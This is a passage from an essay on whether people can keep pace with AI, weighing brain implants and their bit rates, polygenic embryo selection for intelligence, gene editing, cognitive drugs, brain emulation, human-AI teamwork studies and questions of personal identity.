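$$B = \frac{\log_2(N-1)\,(S_c - S_i)}{t}$$

where *N* is the number of squares, *S*꜀ and *S*ᵢ are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and *t* is the time in seconds. On a grid of 35 by 35 squares, one correct click a second earns about 10 bits a second. Neuralink says that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse and that several of its participants have reached this range. One of them passed 10 in his first week. In a 2017 Stanford study, by contrast, three participants had managed between 1.4 and 3.7, as Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* recalls. Implants have therefore improved a great deal, but a megabit is still 100,000 times as much as 10 bits.

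Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports a much higher rate for the company's device, more than 200 bits a second. But in that benchmark, software identified which sounds sheep were hearing. The result shows how much an implant can record, but it is little evidence of how fast a person can decide what to communicate. Paradromics warns that the result may not carry over to other uses.

Musk estimates that humans output less than one bit a second, averaged over a whole day, counting each word or part of a word as one bit. In 2007 Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated that people speak about 16,000 words a day. At about 7.5 bits a word, that would be 1.4 bits a second, which is not far from Musk's figure. But at 160 words a minute, speaking that many words takes only 100 minutes. If speech were what limited people's output, one would expect them to talk for more of the day.

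### Is thought any faster?

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech argue that human behaviour in general carries only about 10 bits a second. They compared many tasks, including typing, movement, perception and memory. Jiang explains that they asked how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. A typist removes uncertainty by choosing one key over another, but not by pressing a key harder, because the text stays the same. At 7.8 bits a word, a very fast typist typing 120 words a minute produces about 16 bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, 100 million times as much as people put out.

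Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski have objected that the limit seems to apply only to deliberate thought. They argue that the unconscious control of movement occupies most of the nervous system's neurons and carries most of its information, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). This is a good objection to applying the figure of 10 bits a second to everything people do. But it doesn't help Musk much, because keeping up with an AI's reasoning requires faster deliberate thought.

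A better reply from advocates of implants is that, if the mouth and hands are a bottleneck, measuring their output can't show how fast the brain works internally. Jiang accepts that nobody has measured this internal speed.

Tasks that need little output while people take in information provide some evidence. The best competitors in memory contests can learn the order of a shuffled pack of cards in about 13 seconds and reproduce it afterwards. There are 52! possible orders, so the right one carries log₂(52!) ≈ 226 bits, which they take in at about 17 bits a second. Reading is another such task, and some apps flash words one after another in the same place so that readers needn't move their eyes. Keith Rayner and colleagues reviewed research on speed reading in 2016 and found that people who read much faster than normal understand less. Musk says he listens to podcasts at up to twice normal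 speed, which would be about 42 bits a second in the unit used above. That suggests people could take in speech somewhat faster than others produce it, but only by a factor of two.

Jiang also argues from anatomy. Mammalian brains differ several-thousandfold in volume, but their main rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals. Producing intentions thousands of times faster than speech would require a brain with very different timing. This argument is speculative, but it fits the evidence from memory and reading. If the slow stage is inside the brain, adding electrodes will make an implant more accurate but won't help its user decide faster.

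### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that healthy people would gain little from implants because they can already use computers through their eyes, hands and voices, without surgery. The retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, comparable to a computer network cable, and the slow step is making sense of that data. He also doubted that people could download knowledge as computers do, because brains don't store it in a standard format. Each brain develops its own way of representing a concept, which an implant would have to learn.

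In Musk's account of language, a person explains an idea by compressing it into a few syllables and hoping the listener can rebuild something similar. Much is lost, and Musk thinks the compression takes up a lot of the brain's effort. If an implant could send the whole idea, a person could communicate things they can't put into words. An AI system that had processed one person's signals for years might learn to interpret them even though no other brain could.

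That is possible, but it assumes that the complete idea exists before anyone puts it into words. Writers often find that they don't know what they think until they try to write it down. Musk concedes that compression may help people find what matters in an idea, and he expects faster communication to be more verbose.

A faster output would also mainly help the AI understand the person. Someone who can't follow a machine's proof would not understand it just by sending the machine more data about their confusion, though the machine might use that data to explain the proof better. The person would still have to hold the proof's parts in mind and relate them, and the limit of about four items applies however the information reaches the brain. Hampson's experiment suggests that implants might one day improve memory directly. That would be a much better reason than a faster link to expect people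 to keep pace, but it would require changing how the brain works.

Musk suggests that merged humans might be the AI's "source of will", supplying the desires while the machines work out how to satisfy them. He doesn't claim that they would think as well as the AI. People could then remain in charge without keeping up, but only if they could check that the machines were doing what people wanted. A faster link doesn't provide a way to check this, so the merger would need some other solution.

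### Would people want them?

According to the investment firm Social Capital, a 2021 Pew Research Center survey found that 78 per cent of Americans would not want a brain chip to improve how they process information. Only 13 per cent thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, and 56 per cent thought it a bad one. Yet 77 per cent favoured using such chips to treat paralysis. The survey came before Neuralink's first human implant, and people may change their minds if they meet healthy users who do better at work. If attitudes don't change, implants would help only a minority to keep pace. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) includes inequality among the problems that such implants would raise.

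Musk himself would wait to augment healthy people until thousands of patients had used implants for years with minimal risk. Current evidence falls far short of that. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that studies are small, some include the same patients, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. He concludes that doctors shouldn't treat any type of implant as generally safe. Neuralink said in January that none of its 21 participants had experienced a serious adverse event caused by the device. But even if the true risk were 13 per cent per person, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no such events among 21 people.

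### What patients can show about enhancement

Trials in paralysed people can show how long electrodes last, how accurately software decodes their signals and how often something goes wrong. Most of this should apply to healthy people too, but they wouldn't benefit in the same way. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, used a computer before his operation by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth. An implant that works as well as a mouse is a huge improvement on that, but a healthy person can already use a mouse. A patient would therefore accept surgical risks that a healthy person might reasonably refuse.

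Patients could still provide the first evidence of enhancement. Musk wants them to be able to communicate faster than other people, and one participant's cursor score is already slightly above the average for people using a computer mouse. If a paralysed person communicated at 50 bits a second, that would be strong evidence against a limit near 10 and would show that speaking had limited how fast people communicate.

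These trials measure words and clicks, so they wouldn't show that the person thought better. In October 2026 Neuralink engineers let a participant who had lost his speech start an AI agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. A healthy person can do the same by speaking to a phone. Researchers could test the merger argument more directly by having volunteers work on difficult problems with the same AI assistant, sometimes through an implant and sometimes through speech or a keyboard. The volunteers would then solve new problems without the assistant, as in Michie's test. If the implant only saved time, they would finish the first problems sooner with it but do no better on the new ones.

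## Genetic selection, brain emulation and working with AI

An implant can carry signals in and out of a brain faster without making the brain better at thinking. Some people hope to improve the thinking itself. Parents can already choose between embryos partly by predicted intelligence, and more ambitious plans involve editing genes or copying a whole brain into a computer. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI as a tool, which is the easiest form of augmentation.

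### How a score ranks embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and usually transfer one embryo at a time. A company can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and calculate a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait from many genetic variants. To build the score, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of adults, and estimate how much each extra copy of a variant goes with a higher or lower result. The score is then

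$$S = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where *w* is a variant's weight and *x* is the number of copies the embryo has (0, 1 or 2). An embryo with two copies of a variant weighted 0.2 and one copy of a variant weighted −0.1 scores 0.3 on those two. The intelligence model sold by Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, uses about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

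Brothers and sisters draw their variants from the same two parents, so the variance of their scores is only about half that in the general population. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. The average gain from transferring the highest-scoring of *n* embryos instead of a random one is therefore

$$G = e_n \times 15\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

*R*² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. *e*ₙ is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos lies above the mean, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. If a score explains 10 per cent of the variance, the spread among siblings is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points, and the best of ten gains about 5 points.

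Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, used this model with a spread of 7.5 points, which would require a score that explained half the variance. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add 11.5 points, the best of 100 about 19 and the best of 1,000 about 24. They concluded that selection alone might have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years, although gains could build up over several generations.

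### Company claims and outside tests

No score comes close to explaining half the variance. Nucleus announced a new one in September 2026 and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points, which is the gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents who didn't select would get an average embryo, so the gain from selecting is about 7 points. Nucleus acknowledges this in its white paper, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The company says the score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance between siblings. Using that figure in the formula also gives a gain of about 7 points.

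Nucleus reached 19 per cent by adjusting its figure to estimate how well the score predicts lasting ability. The siblings had taken a 13-question test that lasts a few minutes, and the results of people who take it twice correlate at only about 0.61. With that reliability, such an adjustment would raise 11.5 per cent to 19. The method is standard, but any error in the reliability carries over into the promised gain.

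Researchers at another company reported a result that works out at about 21 per cent after the same kind of correction, or 7.4 points from ten embryos, the highest figure published so far. They published in a peer-reviewed journal, but the journal let them keep the details of their score secret, so outsiders can't reproduce the result.

| Score | Variance explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
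| Main public score | 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Worked example | 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus's claim | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |

The first row's figure, from *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*, is probably too generous because it comes from people in different families. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies picked up variants that were merely common in well-off families, which are useless for choosing between embryos who will grow up in the same home. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing whether the sibling with the higher score also does better.

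Such tests have given different results. The company researchers whose method is secret found that their score kept about 88 per cent of its effect among siblings. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2025) attributed 10 to 65 per cent of the scores' predictions of school achievement to environmental confounding. *Family income and polygenic scores are independently but not interactively associated with cognitive performance*, a study of American children aged nine and ten, found that differences between families accounted for most of the link between the scores and cognitive performance. If family circumstances produced half of the public score's effect, the gain from using it to select among ten embryos would drop from 3.6 points to 1.8.

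The third row comes from the geneticist Sasha Gusev. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives his estimate, based on a large study of siblings published in 2022, that even the best possible score of this kind would explain 14 per cent. Nucleus claims to have passed this ceiling already, but the two figures may be compatible because Gusev's doesn't correct for unreliable tests. If the tests in that study were as noisy as the 13-question one, the correction would raise his ceiling to 23 per cent. Scene Wiki's *Sasha Gusev* mentions a later preprint that found a mistake in the 2022 study. An older analysis by the writer Gwern, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the limit at 9 points from ten embryos.

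A week before Nucleus launched its score, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately tell parents which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Even if the 19 per cent figure is right, a particular family can't count on the average gain. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.45, a typical estimate, then in about one case in three the chosen child would be less intelligent than a randomly picked embryo would have been.

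### Seven points and twenty-five years

A child conceived early in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who were among the slower forecasters, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. School raises IQ sooner. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five points.

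A small average gain matters more at the extremes. Among 10,000 ordinary children, about 13 have an IQ above 145. If all 10,000 gained 7 points, about 57 would. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) recall in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, has suggested that parents would be interested in tripling a child's chance of getting into MIT. MIT doesn't admit students by IQ, but a gain of 7 points would roughly triple the chance of an IQ above 135. Selection with the public score would less than double it.

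More people of the highest ability could help with the shortage of experts who can read machine-written proofs, but they would still be within the human range and think at human speed.

The gain from embryo selection grows only slowly as the number of embryos increases. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Jonathan Anomaly, of the testing company Herasight, considers *in vitro gametogenesis* a priority. This technique grows eggs or sperm from ordinary cells and could provide hundreds of embryos. But with Nucleus's score, the best of 1,000 embryos would gain only about 15 points, and nobody has yet had a baby from eggs or sperm grown this way.

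### Objections to choosing embryos

Doctors object mainly that nobody has shown that selection works. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called it "a nascent and unproven technology" and advised clinics not to use it yet, Freedom Bunker reports. Couples who need IVF have to pick an embryo somehow, so a company can reasonably argue that, for them, a weak prediction is better than none. Other couples would have to accept hormone injections, an operation to collect eggs and a large bill to gain a few points.

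Selection for one trait also changes others. Some variants associated with high test scores are also associated with autism or anorexia. The company researchers looked at 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favourable associations, such as fewer symptoms of attention disorders. But this part of the study compared children from different families, so it has the same weakness as the early scores. The Infinitesimal describes British data in which the variants' direct effects on a child's intelligence were largely opposite to their apparent effects through the parents. Nobody has a convincing explanation for this, which is a reason for caution about what the scores measure.

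The benefits would also be unequal. Researchers have built the scores mostly from data on people of European descent, and the company's score kept only about 66 per cent of its effect among African American children, so a gain of 7 points would shrink to less than 5. Rich parents could afford more rounds of IVF. Defenders can answer that better data and lower prices would reduce both problems, as they have for other medical tests, though neither is guaranteed.

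The behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer calls Nucleus and its rivals "new eugenics companies", according to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, answers that the "best" baby means one with a lower risk of disease. He could add that twentieth-century eugenicists used state power to sterilise people, whereas his customers choose for themselves. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) argues that the companies nevertheless pressure parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. If most children in a class came from selected embryos, a couple might find it hard to refuse selection. Expensive schools already create the same pressure, but that hardly justifies adding more.

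Martschenko and Trejo want governments to regulate the industry. The rules need not treat every test alike. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus also screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Many such diseases can result from a single faulty gene, so the case for testing for them is much stronger than the case for testing for intelligence.

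### Editing genes and improving adults

Selection is limited to the combinations of genes that the parents produce, while editing could in principle create better ones. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The changes weren't the ones he had intended, and may not have reached every cell.

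Editing for intelligence would be far harder than changing one gene. Thousands of variants influence intelligence, each by a tiny amount, and researchers often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants causes the effect. If each correct edit added 0.2 points and half of the edits hit the right variant, a gain of 7 points would take 70 edits, each with some risk of damaging the DNA elsewhere. Anomaly told SynBioBeta that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

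Drugs work immediately, but not very well. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials in healthy adults and found that methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved test performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Modafinil helped about half as much, and amphetamine had no clear effect. The drugs may even make people worse at harder problems. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people one of the three drugs or a placebo and asked them to fill a knapsack with the most valuable items under a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but chose less well.

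Electrical stimulation has a mixed record. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues found no reliable benefit from single sessions of weak direct current in healthy adults. Shrey Grover and colleagues had better results in 2022 with alternating current matched to brain rhythms. People aged 65 to 88 received 20 minutes of stimulation on four consecutive days, and their memory for word lists was still better a month later. Their memory had probably declined with age, so the current may have restored some of what they had lost. Neither drugs nor currents have given a healthy adult a lasting gain that would help much in understanding a higher intelligence.

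### Copying a brain into a computer

Brain emulation would change far more. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). First, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and scan each one with a microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images and maps its connections. Finally, a computer simulates the mapped neurons sending signals to one another. If the simulation were accurate enough, it should think as the original person did. Engineers could then run it faster or make copies, which would turn one human mind into a speed or collective superintelligence.

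The largest complete brain map is of the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In 2025 another group mapped a male's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from the female's map. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the signals reached the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Experiments on living flies supported many of the model's predictions.

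Researchers have also mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The images take up about 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so images of a whole one would take up about 2 zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Tracing errors are an even bigger problem. The FlyWire project needed about 33 years of human labour to correct them in its map of a fly brain. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons, so at the same rate it would take 20 million years of labour, nearly all of which AI would have to do.

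Some simulations are already much larger than these maps. A Chinese team reported in 2024 that it had simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. But the team estimated the connections from brain scans that can't show individual neurons, so the simulation wasn't a copy of any particular person's brain.

The remaining problem is that a wiring diagram leaves out much of what neurons do, and better microscopes wouldn't solve it. The diagram doesn't show exactly how strong each connection is, how hormones and other chemicals alter it, or how it changes when the animal learns. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. If emulating a person requires AI that can trace billions of neurons and work out how they behave, emulation may arrive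 too late to help people keep pace with AI.

### What people add to a machine

People can work with AI now, without waiting for genetic selection or brain emulation. The hope is that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone, as they once did in chess. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than skill at chess. Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 tournament, mixed teams won 53 games and computers alone won 42.

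The advantage didn't last. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the position worse. Correspondence chess still allows players to use computers, and nearly all its top games end in draws, which leaves the human little chance to make a difference.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments on a wide range of other tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images.

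A person can make a good AI system's results worse. Suppose the AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the person answers 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person will be right on 7 of the AI's 10 mistakes but wrong on 27 questions that the AI gets right. If the team goes with the person in a third of these cases, regardless of who is right, it corrects about 2 mistakes and makes 9 new ones. The team then gets 83 answers right, compared with 90 for the AI alone. The person can help only by knowing when to disagree, which is hard for someone who can't check the answer.

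Vaccaro and her colleagues combined experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested older kinds of AI. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a later test, first reported in 2025. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Some model users left out important symptoms, and some ignored the right answer when the model gave it.

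Experts can do better. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women compared standard breast screening with screening in which AI sorted the X-rays and marked suspicious areas for radiologists. In results published in 2025, radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers and had 44 per cent fewer X-rays to read. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

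In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks in software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up in early 2026, developers appeared to work faster with AI, but METR considered the data unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it.

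People still add something, mostly on long tasks where it is unclear what a good answer would be. In AI research, for example, the systems still often need human help. The best systems no longer need that help on short questions with definite answers, including many in mathematics.

Michie wanted machines to make people better on their own, but working with AI can also leave people less able to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the share of unassisted examinations in which the doctors found one fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The researchers didn't assign the doctors at random, so something else might have caused the drop.

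### Augmenting people first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people should become more intelligent before they build much stronger AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI goals that are safe for people, and that researchers may not get a second chance after a mistake. They want an international ban on developing it. Since a ban might not last for ever, they suggest using the time to augment human intelligence, hoping that more capable researchers could solve the problem, or at least recognise a bad solution.

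Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work with them, surveyed the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He wants much larger gains than embryo selection offers and puts most of his hope in altering or assembling the genomes of future children. One idea, which nobody can yet carry out in humans, is to choose the better-scoring copy of each chromosome from each parent. That would mean 44 choices between two copies, leaving aside the sex chromosomes. With Nucleus's claimed score, each choice would add about 0.56 points on average, for a total of about 24, compared with 7 from choosing the best of ten embryos.

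The plan has an advantage over merging with machines because augmented children would still have human brains and upbringings, so people know far more about what they might want than about what a new kind of AI might. But the orthogonality thesis applies to humans too. Some very intelligent people are cruel or reckless, and a few augmented ones might do great harm. Augmented people might also speed up AI instead of making it safe, as clever people have done so far. Advocates can answer that thousands of augmented people, brought up in many different families, would be unlikely to share one bad goal.

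The most serious objection is how long this would take. If scientists perfected chromosome selection in 2035, the first children would be 25 in about 2060, and a ban would have to hold until then. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their plan needs a ban, and would say that a difficult plan is better than a fatal one. But governments that could keep a ban for over 30 years might also manage to develop AI slowly and carefully without augmentation. The case for augmenting people first is strongest if a ban can last for decades but not indefinitely, and if unaugmented researchers would fail even with that much time.

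Inequality is also a problem for this plan. If only a few people received the treatment, everyone else might depend on a small group whose reasoning they couldn't follow, much as they might otherwise depend on machines. A public programme open to all would reduce this danger but add to the cost and delay.

### Would it still be the same person?

The philosopher Susan Schneider asks in *Artificial You* (2019) whether an adult who became able to understand a higher intelligence through one of these methods would still be the same person. Her answer depends on what a person is, and she warns that people who try to upload their minds or merge with AI may end their own lives by mistake.

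Many supporters of uploading assume that a person is a pattern of memories, character and ways of thinking, and that the pattern could run on any suitable machine. Schneider objects that a pattern can have more than one copy. If a scanner copied a woman's brain without hurting her, the copy would remember her childhood and believe that it was her, but she would still be lying in the scanner. They can't both be her, since they would go on to live different lives, and the original seems to have the better claim. If the scan destroyed her brain, as today's mapping methods would, it is hard to see why her death would turn the copy into her.

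Moravec tried to avoid this by having his imaginary surgeon replace the brain a little at a time, so that two complete people never existed at once. Schneider thinks gradual change is risky too. Each enhancement might seem harmless, but after enough of them little of the original memory or character might remain, and there is no accepted theory of where to stop. She recommends humility about the question and caution about any enhancement that depends on the answer.

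The philosopher Derek Parfit argued instead, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that survival matters to people because of the links of memory and character between their present and future selves, and that these links could matter just as much without strict identity. On his view, the woman could care about her copy almost as she cares about her own future. The copy would still have her intentions, even if there were no answer to whether it was "really" her.

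If an emulated physicist understood a machine's theory and found a way to explain it, her colleagues could learn from her whether or not she was the same person as before. But if Schneider's worry was right, someone who had the operation to understand the theory herself would have gained nothing, and she would no longer be there to find out.
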